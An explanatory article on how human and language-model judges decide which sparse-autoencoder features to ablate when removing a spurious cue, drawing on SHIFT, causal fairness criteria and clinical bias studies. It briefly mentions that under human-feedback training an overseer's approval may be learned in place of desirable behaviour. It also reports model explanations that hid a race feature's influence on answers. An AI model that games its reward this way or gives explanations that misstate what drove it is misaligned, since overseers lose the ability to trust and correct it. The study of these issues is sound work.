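# Reliability of Human and Language-Model Judgments That a Dictionary Feature Is Irrelevant to the Task

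## What the judge is asked, and why the answer matters

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of simpler parts called features. Many features are easy to interpret, such as one that is strongly active on words about nursing or another on female names. Researchers can use features to repair a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that relies on something it should ignore. They delete the features behind the classifier's decisions that a judge has marked as having nothing to do with the task. In the original work the researchers were the judges, though *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) gave part of that role to a language model. The judge's verdicts determine which features are deleted, so mistaken verdicts also change the classifier.

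### Features and ablation

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. That list is the activation. Its individual entries, the neurons, rarely mean anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder gets around this by learning a large dictionary of directions in the space of activations and describing each activation with only a few of them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

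$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature, a fixed direction of length one. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's strength on the token in question, which is never negative and is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, so the equation is exact by construction. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations closely from few features.

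Each dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, holds 32,768 features, according to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them. In the dictionaries for the residual stream (the running activation that each layer reads and adds to), between 54 and 108 features are active on an average token, depending on the layer. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) put the error term at 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

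Ablating a feature removes its contribution, usually by setting its strength to zero. If a feature has strength 3 on the token "she", ablating it subtracts three times the feature's direction from the activation at that token, and the later layers compute from what remains. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines ablation this way, as a subtraction followed by the rest of the model's normal run. Tokens on which the feature had no strength do not change at that point in the model. The error term does not change either, so information that the dictionary missed passes through whatever the judge decides. This limits what any judge can achieve, and the limit matters in practice. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated a well-known repair experiment with specialised dictionaries and found features that a general-purpose dictionary had left in the error term.

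### SHIFT on the Bias in Bios data

That experiment comes from Marks and colleagues, who introduced a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They tried it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender. The task is to classify each biography as a nurse's or a professor's.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critical post on the experiment, reproduces two of the texts. One describes a woman who rose from nursing assistant to nurse manager at a burn treatment centre. It uses "she" and "her" and mentions that she is a mother of two. The other describes an electrical engineer with a doctorate and several university posts, and uses "he" and "his". A classifier could therefore label each text correctly from either the person's work or their gender. Gender is a cue here, meaning that it predicts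 the label in the training data but the classifier is not meant to use it.

Marks and colleagues made the cue as strong as possible by training on an ambiguous set that held only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They tested on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. To build the classifier, they averaged the activations of one late layer over all the tokens in a biography and fitted a logistic regression to the result. They left the language model unchanged.

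SHIFT then takes four steps. The researcher first ranks features by their effect, meaning how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if a feature's strength went to zero. The 19 dictionaries for Pythia-70M contain more than 600,000 features, too many to set to zero one at a time. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the error changes as a feature's strength changes, taken at ten points between zero and full strength. They summed each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average passed a threshold.

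A person then inspects each remaining feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues did this on Neuronpedia, which displays the texts where a feature activates most strongly and the words whose predicted probability it raises or lowers most. The texts came from a large general corpus, so they showed how a feature behaves in ordinary writing, not in the biographies.

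They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant and, in the third step, ablated those 55. The optional last step refits the logistic regression on the same ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model. The repair removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. With Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, they inspected 46 features and rejected 43.

The judges rejected more than four in five of the 55 features, but the list was easier to judge than its length suggests. Many of the features simply detect gendered pronouns or names, and only a few have to do with occupation. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* points out that ten of them belong to the dictionary at the embedding, where an activation depends on the token alone. Judging one of these is close to reading a word list, and the post argues that the whole task is too simple to validate the method.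 The judges had also built the ambiguous set and knew to look for gender, whereas SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows the cue beforehand. Their verdicts therefore don't show how a less informed judge would do on a harder case.

Marks and colleagues gave no verdict on Gemma features that are strong mainly on the marker that opens every text. These features can have large effects on the output, but the researchers could not interpret them, so they left them out of the inspection and did not ablate them, which kept them in the classifier by default.

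### Two questions inside one verdict

Two features from the Pythia classifier show what a verdict involves. The first, attn_3/22029, is number 22,029 in the dictionary for the attention output of layer 3 (attention moves information between tokens). It activates strongly on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". Marks and colleagues ablated it. They kept the second, resid_2/31098, which comes from the residual stream at layer 2 and activates strongly on nursing words, including "RN" and "nurse".

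To reach each verdict, the judge must decide what the feature encodes and, separately, whether that is relevant to the task. The captions in the paper state the first plainly but hedge the second. They say that attn_3/22029 detects female-related words, and then that it "probably contributes to preferences for the spurious correlate of gender". They also state plainly what the nursing feature responds to, but use "probably" when describing its bearing on the task.

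A judge can misread what a feature encodes. Neuronpedia automatically labels another Pythia-70M feature, number 26,969 in the residual stream at layer 1, as "terminology related to the nursing profession". The tokens it promotes most include "maid", "hurst", "assistant" and "ctomy". A judge who saw only those tokens could easily take it for a feature about domestic service, or for noise. People also make a more systematic mistake. When Marks and colleagues asked annotators to describe features in a separate exercise, the annotators often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. For example, a feature might respond strongly to the word "her", but its strongest examples might all happen to come from hospital stories. A judge who described it as "hospital care" would reasonably keep it, leaving the gender cue in the classifier.

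Judging relevance is a separate source of error from interpreting a feature, because the same interpretation can lead to opposite verdicts. If the task were to work out which person a pronoun refers to, a feature for female-related words would be useful, and ablating attn_3/22029 would be a mistake. Marks and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that feature labels may vary across annotators and with the task of interest. Judges can also disagree within the nurse-or-professor task. For example, a feature that responds strongly to words about looking after children could reflect a paediatric nurse's duties, or the line about family at the end of a biography. Two judges might agree completely on which words the feature responds to and still disagree on whether an occupation classifier should use it. Showing them more examples of the same kind would not necessarily help.

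A judge can also be wrong about what a feature encodes without this changing the verdict. A judge who took attn_3/22029 for a feature about marriage would ablate it too, so a tally of verdicts would show perfect agreement with the authors. I would not read much into such agreement on its own, since judges can agree on a verdict while having different or even mistaken ideas of what the feature is.

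### Wrong removals and missed cues

A wrong removal is the ablation of a feature that the task needs. Ablating resid_2/31098 would have removed one signal of nursing vocabulary from the later layers, leaving the classifier with less evidence for identifying any nurse, male or female. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) gives a measured example from a language model for clinical text. In separate runs, blocking features related to mortality lowered performance, while blocking the same number of features related to artifacts of the records raised it. Since the number of features was equal, the difference came from the choice of features.

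The opposite error is a missed cue, where the judge keeps a feature that carries the cue. If attn_3/22029 stays, female-related words in a woman professor's biography can still push the classifier towards "nurse". This error harms women professors and male nurses. The classifier still labels biographies like those in the ambiguous set correctly, so the error can't be detected from the training data.

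When only ambiguous data are available for refitting, a missed cue is harder to undo than a wrong removal. After a wrong removal, the logistic regression can put more weight on other features that carry similar information about occupation. Something like this happened with Gemma, where the ablations damaged performance and refitting on the ambiguous set restored it. Refitting gives no such help with a missed cue, because gender still predicts every label in that set and nothing in the data favors reducing the cue's weight. That weight could even increase if wrong removals have taken away much of the information about occupation.

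When a unit encodes both the cue and something the task needs, neither verdict is safe, because ablating the unit hurts the task and keeping it preserves the cue. Marks and colleagues also tried ablating individual neurons, using the balanced set to find those most implicated in predicting gender. This worked less well than SHIFT because the same neurons were useful for predicting occupation. Features usually separate the cue from the task information better than neurons do, but how well depends on the dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, tests new dictionaries on this with a benchmark adapted from SHIFT, which ablates the features that encode a cue and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

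### Why the labels cannot replace the judge

A person has to judge which features the classifier should use because the labels in the ambiguous set don't determine this, as labels normally would. Every nurse in the set is a woman and every professor is a man, so a classifier that uses only occupation and one that uses only gender can make identical predictions on every biography, with identical error. The ranking in SHIFT doesn't show which features are relevant either. A feature for "she" and a feature for "RN" can both have large effects, and the size of the effect shows only that the classifier uses them.

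With a few labelled examples of male nurses and female professors, researchers could give those cases more weight in training, or train to maximise accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier methods depend on labelled data of this kind, in which the cue predicts the label less well than the intended signal does. Such data may be unavailable, for instance when the examples of each class come from a different source. Marks and colleagues also mention the concern that, when language models are trained on human feedback, an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may predict the reward equally well.

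*UNMASK* (2026) observes that existing methods need a person to identify the cue, and automates that step. A language model proposes surface patterns as true-or-false tests on the text, and the pipeline checks the patterns statistically and then tests whether removing them changes the classifier's predictions. Passing the last test shows that the classifier uses a pattern, but on the ambiguous set "she" and "RN" could both pass. Only "RN" is relevant, because the task concerns occupation, not gender. That fact comes from whoever set the task, and the judge still has to apply it to each feature.

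## Deciding when a correlated attribute is relevant to the task

For a feature like "she" or "RN", a judge needs to know only that the task concerns occupation, not gender. A feature for words about maternity wards and midwifery is harder to judge because it relates to both nursing and women. Judges who agree on what such a feature represents may still disagree about whether it is relevant, so a team has to choose a criterion for relevance before anyone inspects a feature.

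### A cue is unintended, however well it predicts

Marks and colleagues argue that the problem with an unintended signal is simply that nobody intended it, and that methods for removing such signals should reflect this. They reject the description, common among researchers, of these signals as weak predictors that match the label in the training data but less often elsewhere. In their ambiguous set, gender predicts the label perfectly but should still be removed. If they are right, measuring an attribute's predictive power cannot settle whether it is relevant.

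If accuracy is all that matters, a cue that predicted the label perfectly everywhere would do no harm. But a cue that predicts the label perfectly in the training data may not do so elsewhere.

On this view, relevance depends on what someone wants the classifier to do, so it can change while the data stay the same. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* illustrates this clearly with classifiers trained on ambiguous sets like the one for SHIFT. The researchers scored each classifier twice on balanced data, once against gender and once against profession. The table gives the accuracies before ablation and the best accuracies after it.

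| Model | Professions | Features ablated | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

The Pythia-70M classifiers relied mostly on gender, so the researchers ablated gender features to improve the classification of profession. The Gemma-2-2B classifiers relied mainly on profession, so removing gender could not have changed them much. The researchers therefore reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve the classification of gender. Although they did this only to compare dictionaries, it means that a feature for nursing words should be kept when the task is to classify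 profession and ablated when the task is to classify gender.

The language-model judge in these experiments scored each feature from 0 to 4 for its relation to concepts such as "gender" and "nurse". Such scores record only what the feature encodes, so they stay valid when someone reverses the task. A verdict of "irrelevant" depends on the task, so a team that stores only verdicts has to judge the features again whenever the task changes.

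### Four criteria

The declared task often doesn't settle difficult cases, such as those involving maternity wards, because the person who wrote it probably didn't consider them. Judges then apply their own criterion, usually without stating it.

A judge may use the definition of the class to decide whether an attribute is relevant. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls a visual attribute core if it is always part of the definition of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. For the class "drake", the bird's head is core and the water around it is spurious. A classifier can depend more on spurious attributes than on core ones. In drake pictures, adding noise to any spurious region lowered the accuracy of a standard image classifier by at least 41.5 per cent, while adding noise to the core regions lowered it by at most 4.6 per cent.

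The wording of such a definition affects which attributes people mark as spurious. Singla and Feizi at first told crowdworkers that an attribute was spurious if removing it would not change the label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for the class "dog", because a dog is still recognisable without them. This wording tests whether an attribute is redundant rather than whether it is spurious. In a biography of several sentences, nearly every clue to the person's occupation is redundant. For example, a text about managing a burn unit would still plainly describe a nurse if it left out "RN". A judge who applied the removal wording consistently would therefore ablate most of the occupation features.

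Even with better wording, the definition works better for classifying objects than for making predictions about people. For example, being female makes a urinary tract infection more likely, even though it isn't part of the definition of the infection.

A causal criterion handles that case better. The judge asks whether the attribute has a causal connection with the label or merely accompanies it in the data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put a related idea into mathematical form. Let $X$ be the text, $Y$ the label, and $Z$ an attribute that should not influence the prediction. Write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability one,

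$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For biographies, this means the classifier gives a nurse the same label it would have given if the nurse had been the other gender.

An invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect, which Veitch and colleagues write as $X_Z^{\perp}$. Some of the text that $Z$ does affect, such as "she", has no causal connection with the label, so the classifier loses nothing useful by ignoring it. Other parts have a causal connection with both $Z$ and the label. Suppose a classifier predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and its developers want it to ignore whether the review is positive. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which makes it more helpful. The invariant classifier can't use that extra detail because it comes from the enthusiasm.

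Veitch and colleagues call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ purely spurious if $Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$. This means that once we know $Z$ and the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. They prove that outside this special case, an invariant classifier may ignore information that would have been useful in every setting. Their condition makes precise what it means for a classifier to ignore an attribute such as gender, but they leave it to the analyst to decide which dependences count as spurious, and call this a "problem-specific judgement".

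Researchers can check part of the condition on ordinary data. When the label affects the text, as an occupation affects a biography, invariance implies that $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, meaning that among people with the same occupation, the classifier's output must not depend on gender. On the ambiguous set, where occupation and gender always go together, every classifier passes this check, even one that uses only the word "she", so the judge has to imagine the missing biographies with other combinations of occupation and gender.

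A judge could also ask whether the attribute predicts the label in other settings. Veitch and colleagues trained a helpfulness classifier on reviews in which positive sentiment and helpfulness went together only 30 per cent of the time. It did worse than chance on test reviews where they went together 80 per cent of the time. A judge who looked for stability would have rejected sentiment here, but would also accept any cue whose correlation with the label happened to be widespread. If most nurses were women in every hospital that used a classifier, the judge would accept female pronouns, to the disadvantage of male nurses. Marks and colleagues' objection to predictive power applies here too, since stability is predictive power measured on several datasets.

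For attributes such as gender, race and religion, law or policy may decide whether they are relevant. A rule that names only the protected attribute gives the judge no guidance on the many attributes correlated with it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is admission to Berkeley, where women had a lower overall rate of admission than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will not regard the overall gap as discrimination in the admission decision.

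A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute also influences, but which people have decided should not affect the prediction. Examples are a person's name or the language spoken at home. A classifier with output $R$ shows no proxy discrimination based on the proxy $P$ if

$$\mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p)) = \mathbb{P}(R \mid do(P=p')) \quad \text{for all } p, p'$$

where $do(P=p)$ means setting the proxy to $p$ by intervention. If $P$ is a name, replacing everyone's name with "Mary" must give the same distribution of predictions as replacing it with "Mark".

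Kilbertus and colleagues also distinguish two ways to treat unclassified variables. The sceptical view objects to every influence of the protected attribute unless it passes through a resolving variable. The benevolent view allows every influence unless it passes through a proxy. In feature inspection, a sceptical judge ablates a gender-related feature unless someone has justified it, and a benevolent judge keeps it unless someone has listed it as a proxy. Two judges with the same list can therefore disagree about any feature that is not on it.

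This judgement can't be made from data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the variables can generally determine whether a classifier discriminates in the sceptic's sense, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables. This is because different causal structures can produce identical data. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes the classification of variables as a deliberate judgement call by modellers and stakeholders, but an annotator working through a list of features is usually neither a modeller nor a stakeholder.

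A policy that only forbids discrimination is also too vague to apply. It might require demographic parity, where the prediction is independent of the protected attribute, or equalised odds, where the prediction is independent of the attribute among people with the same true label. Veitch and colleagues note that these two conditions are generally incompatible.

The table applies the four criteria to three attributes.

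| Criterion | "She", for nurse or professor | Water, for a drake | Patient's sex, for a urinary tract disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the definition | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Causally relevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Stable across settings | Relevant if most nurses are women in all of them | Relevant unless some settings show drakes on land | Relevant |
| Permitted by law or policy | Irrelevant if the policy protects gender | No rule applies | Relevant if the policy allows clinical use |

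The causal criterion gives the most sensible results here, but to apply it the judge must know why an attribute and a label are correlated, which is often the hardest part in medicine.

### Sex and race in medical records

A patient's sex or ancestry can affect their risk of a disease, as well as how staff treat them and what staff write down. A model trained on medical records learns both kinds of association without distinguishing them.

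van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested three models that predict diagnoses and the risk of death from hospital admission notes. They changed the mention of a patient's gender, age or ethnicity and left the rest of the note alone. One model gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders, which is plausible because of differences in anatomy. The models also gave older patients a higher probability of acute kidney failure. But two of them lowered the probability of many diagnoses when the note mentioned that the patient was African American, which could lead doctors to overlook disease. All three predicted a lower risk of death for transgender patients. The training data contained only seven such mentions, probably of fairly young people, so an older transgender patient could receive a falsely reassuring prediction.

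The most accurate model was also the most sensitive to mentions of gender and ethnicity. van Aken and colleagues chose not to check the altered predictions against recorded diagnoses, because those records likely contain existing biases in diagnosis and treatment. They conclude that attempts to remove bias have to follow medical knowledge about which characteristics are risk factors. Someone judging features therefore can't automatically mark "sex" or "race" for ablation.

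Deleting explicit mentions of race does not solve the problem either. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) removed words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes at two large hospitals, then trained models to predict whether the patient was Black or white. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random Black patient above a random white patient, so 0.5 is chance.) At the first hospital, it still reached 0.73 without the 25 most predictive words for each race.

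Some of the predictive words reflect real differences in disease. Sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes are more common among Black patients, and their notes mention these conditions more often. Words like "bruising", "reddened" and "pale" predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should record these signs for everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that staff may be missing these signs on darker skin. Other differences concerned how the nurses described people. Among married women, notes mentioned a husband for 64 per cent of white patients and 50 per cent of Black patients. The phrase "very difficult" was more common in notes about Black patients, but so was "difficult stick", which only means it is hard to get a needle into a vein.

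To separate these cases, a judge can ask whether the association would remain if every patient received the same care and equally careful notes. The association with sickle cell anaemia would remain, but the one with bruising would probably shrink or disappear. This question does not settle every case, because a disease may be more common in one group due to poverty or poor care earlier in life. The higher rate then results from unequal treatment but is also a real risk for the patient.

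In a model that detects skin damage, a feature for bruising is plainly relevant, so ablating it would be a mistake. But if nurses record fewer bruises on Black patients, the model will miss more of those patients' injuries, and judging the feature relevant or irrelevant won't correct the nurses' records.

A judge also cannot always tell that a feature carries information about race. Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten notes that did not explicitly mention race. The physicians guessed the patient's race correctly 54 per cent of the time and agreed with one another barely more than by chance. In about three quarters of their answers, they said they were guessing completely.

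Models can reproduce unequal treatment through such hidden signals. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. A model trained on this data, which did not explicitly mention race, recommended treatment less often for Black patients. When the gap in the training decisions was 30 percentage points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10 points.

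Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran hospital discharge summaries through the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 and trained a classifier to predict from the dictionary features whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mention race. In both models, the most predictive feature responds to references to African-American identity. In the smaller model, it is also active on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, and on preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients.

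They then raised the strength of this feature while each model judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so readers could not have learned from them that the feature affected the answers.

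Whether race was relevant depended on the task. In one set of tests, the model had to decide from a patient's notes whether there was a risk of cocaine abuse, gestational hypertension or uterine fibroids. Ahsan and Wallace treated race as irrelevant, even though the last two conditions are more common among Black patients, because the model was supposed to find evidence in the particular patient's history, and a general statistic isn't evidence of that kind. The same statistic might be relevant for a tool that decides whom to screen. In another test, about pain relief, race was irrelevant because every patient described should have received medication.

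They wanted race to have no influence on predictions where it is irrelevant to the task. They did not want demographic parity, which would make predictions independent of race altogether and can lead a model to ignore clinical facts that happen to be associated with race.

Ablation worked in a simple setting but mostly failed in realistic ones. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent patients with a given condition, the models made far too many of them Black. The table compares ablating a single feature with instructing the models to avoid stereotypes.

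| Condition | Share of Black patients before | With the instruction | With the feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better. For the last two conditions, this can be true only up to a point, because a realistic set of patients would still include a disproportionate number of Black women.

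In tests on patient notes and pain relief, Ahsan and Wallace changed only the stated race and compared how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". Race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model, though in one the model favoured Black patients for pain relief. They then ablated every feature they had identified as being about race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This narrowed the gap slightly in two cases and had no effect in the other three. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five. All of the ablated features may have been correctly judged irrelevant. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex tasks race is spread across features for clinical concepts, which a judge would have good reason to keep.

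### What a correct removal can cost

Removing a cue can make a classifier less accurate even if the judge was right to call it irrelevant. Sometimes the relevant attributes are too noisy to predict the label well by themselves, or the removal damages them. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even without these problems. (Their "features" are attributes of the data, not directions in a dictionary.)

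Khani and Liang analyse a linear model with a vector $z$ of relevant attributes. These determine both the label, $y = \theta^{\star\top} z$, and the cue, $s = \beta^{\star\top} z$, so the cue adds no information beyond $z$. There are fewer training examples than attributes, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

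In one of their examples, the true weights on three attributes are $\theta^{\star} = (2, 2, 2)$, and the cue $s$ is a weighted sum of the same attributes, with weights $\beta^{\star} = (1, 2, -2)$. The only training example is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, with $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without the cue, the model learns the weights $(2, 0, 0)$, because the second and third attributes are zero in that example. With the cue, it can fit the example by putting a weight of 1 on the first attribute and 1 on the cue, which gives a smaller sum of squared weights. But the cue depends on all three attributes, so the model's effective weights are $(2, 2, -2)$. The second weight is now correct, but the third is further from its true value than it was without the cue. Removing the cue therefore hurts groups whose members differ mainly in the second attribute and helps those whose members differ mainly in the third.

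The general result uses a matrix $\Pi$ that projects onto the directions covered by the training data, and a matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$ that describes how the attributes vary in the test group. Define

$$a = \beta^{\star\top}\Pi\theta^{\star}, \qquad b = \beta^{\star\top}(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)\theta^{\star}$$

Here $a$ measures how far the cue and the label agree in directions that the training data cover, and $b$ does the same for directions they do not cover. Removing the cue increases the error exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and

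$$\left|\frac{a}{1+\beta^{\star\top}\Pi\beta^{\star}}\right| < \left|\frac{2b}{\beta^{\star\top}(I-\Pi)\Sigma(I-\Pi)\beta^{\star}}\right|$$

The left side is the size of the weight the model gives to the cue. Roughly, removing the cue does harm if the agreement seen in training continues in new directions and the model has not put too much weight on the cue. In the example, if the second and third attributes are uncorrelated, removal hurts a group only when the mean square of the second is more than three times that of the third.

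The condition depends on how the relevant attributes are distributed, so neither of two common safeguards is enough. Removing the cue can increase the error even if the cue and the label depend on entirely separate attributes, and even in a balanced dataset, where the cue and the label are independent.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks trained on celebrity photographs and on online comments. Removing the cue lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a gain of 30 per cent to a loss of 7 per cent. In the photographs, removing hair colour also made the model more sensitive to whether the person wore earrings. Further training with unlabelled data brought average accuracy back to about its original level without restoring the dependence on the removed cue.

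These experiments compare models trained with and without the cue, whereas ablation edits an existing model. The results therefore apply most directly to SHIFT's optional refitting step. They still give judges a reason not to treat a loss of accuracy as proof that a feature was wrongly removed. A judge who reverses a verdict whenever accuracy falls is using predictive power as the criterion for relevance.

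### A feature for maternity and midwifery

A feature in the nurse-or-professor classifier might activate strongly on "midwife", "labour ward" and "antenatal clinic", and sometimes on "maternity leave". Even if two judges agreed on this description, whether they kept the feature would depend on the criterion for relevance.

A judge who counts an attribute as relevant only if it is part of the definition of a nurse would ablate a feature for maternity care, since most nurses do not work in that area. By the same standard, the judge would also have to ablate features for burns units and intensive care. A judge who requires only that the attribute describe work nurses do can keep the maternity care feature, but then has to know whether the task counts midwives as nurses, because some countries treat midwifery as a separate profession.

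Judges who apply a causal criterion can also disagree about the midwifery feature. Midwifery is a kind of work, so it is causally connected with the occupation label, and a judge who asks only about that connection will keep the feature. But gender influences who goes into midwifery, and if a particular nurse had been a man, the biography might have described a different ward. A judge who requires strict counterfactual invariance to gender will therefore exclude the feature, at least as far as gender explains the choice of ward.

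In most settings, the feature's stability is a reason to keep it. The exception would be biographies from a university midwifery department, where the same words describe professors.

Under a policy on gender, whether the feature is kept depends on how the people responsible classify a nurse's specialty. The feature is kept if they accept specialty as a resolving variable and ablated if they call it a proxy. If they have not considered the question, the sceptical judge ablates the feature and the benevolent judge keeps it.

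Marks and colleagues kept a feature for nursing words, which "labour ward" resembles, and ablated one for female-related words, which "maternity leave" resembles. The classifier is meant to identify people's work, so it seems best to keep the feature in question if it is strong mainly on descriptions of work. Male nurses may benefit less from it, as fewer of them work on labour wards, but it would not lead the classifier to label a woman a nurse because she is a woman. This argument for keeping the feature does not hold if it is strong mainly on maternity leave.

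### What the written guideline should state

The dog's limbs show how much can depend on one sentence of instructions, so a team should try out its wording on a few features before the real work starts. For the nurse-or-professor task, a guideline might read as follows:

> The classifier should decide from a biography whether a person works as a nurse or a professor. Count midwives as nurses. Keep a feature if it mainly responds to work, training, qualifications or workplaces, even if more women than men do that work. Ablate it if it mainly responds to gender, names, family or appearance. Do not consider how strongly the feature affects the classifier, or whether accuracy falls without it. If you understand the feature but these rules do not cover it, ablate it and write down why. If you cannot tell what it responds to, record that as a separate answer.

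This guideline settles what "irrelevant to the task" means in doubtful cases, treats a nurse's specialty as a resolving variable, and adopts the sceptic's default for features that the rules do not cover. Another team might prefer to keep those features, but all its judges should follow the same default. The guideline should also ask judges to describe each feature before giving a verdict, so that the team can see whether two judges disagreed about what the feature encodes or about its relevance.

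In medicine, the guideline has to name the outcome that the model predicts and the role that each patient characteristic may play. A judge can follow "Sex is relevant to urinary tract disorders and irrelevant to the decision to give pain relief," but "Ignore sex unless clinically relevant" leaves a judge who may have no medical training to decide when sex is relevant. Clinicians should write this part of the guideline and say whether the model is meant to use general facts about a population or only evidence about the individual patient.

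Some features are relevant to the task only for some inputs. Judges should be free to call such a feature "conditionally relevant" if they can state the condition in terms that another person could check. "Relevant on words about maternity care, irrelevant on maternity leave" meets this requirement, but "partly about gender" does not. The judge should also have seen examples where the feature is relevant and examples where it is irrelevant, and should not use this verdict to express uncertainty.

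The researchers must also be able to act on a conditional verdict. SHIFT can't apply one, because it ablates a feature on every input. The researchers would have to ablate the feature only on inputs where the judge considers it irrelevant, which requires a reliable way to detect those inputs. If they can't detect them, the guideline should also ask for an unconditional verdict based on which error would be worse for the task. For the maternity feature, the judge would have to choose between losing some evidence about midwives and letting a mention of maternity leave count towards "nurse". When a medical model predicts several outcomes, it is simpler to ask for a separate verdict on each one. The researchers can then keep a feature for the patient's sex when predicting urinary tract disorders and ablate it in a separate run for pain relief.

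## Choosing the evidence, and how top-activating examples mislead

A judge who follows this guideline sees only a page of evidence about a feature, usually some texts, some words and a few numbers. The design of that page limits which mistakes the judge can catch.

### What an evidence page contains

To build a feature's page, researchers run the language model over a large collection of texts and record the feature's strength on every token. They cut the texts into short passages, often of 32 tokens, sort the passages by the feature's highest strength in each, and print the top few with the active tokens marked. These are the top-activating examples, and many pages show no other texts. These examples leave out what the feature does at lower strengths, and passages this short can't show a pattern that spans a longer text.

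Some pages add passages that activate the feature more weakly. These are more typical of its behaviour but often harder to interpret. Other pages add passages that don't activate the feature at all, so the judge can check where a description stops applying. If researchers choose these at random, most will have so little in common with the activating passages that they expose only crude mistakes.

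Researchers compute the promoted tokens from the model's weights, without using any text. They pass the feature's direction through the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores. The list shows only the feature's direct effect on the next token, not what activates the feature or what later layers do with it.

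Researchers can also ablate the feature on particular texts and show what changes. This is the most direct evidence of what a feature does, but like SHIFT's ranking, it may not distinguish a feature for "she" from one for "RN".

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the apparent meaning of a direction can change completely depending on the collection of texts. BERT is an older language model that can summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The researchers picked one of these numbers, neuron 221, and looked for the sentences on which it was highest.

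The Quora questions that most activated the neuron were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the top sentences from novels, a character took something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists could have written a confident description of the neuron that would not have fit the other two.

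To find out how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences from four collections and marked any patterns, without knowing which sets held top-activating sentences and which held random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons but only 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

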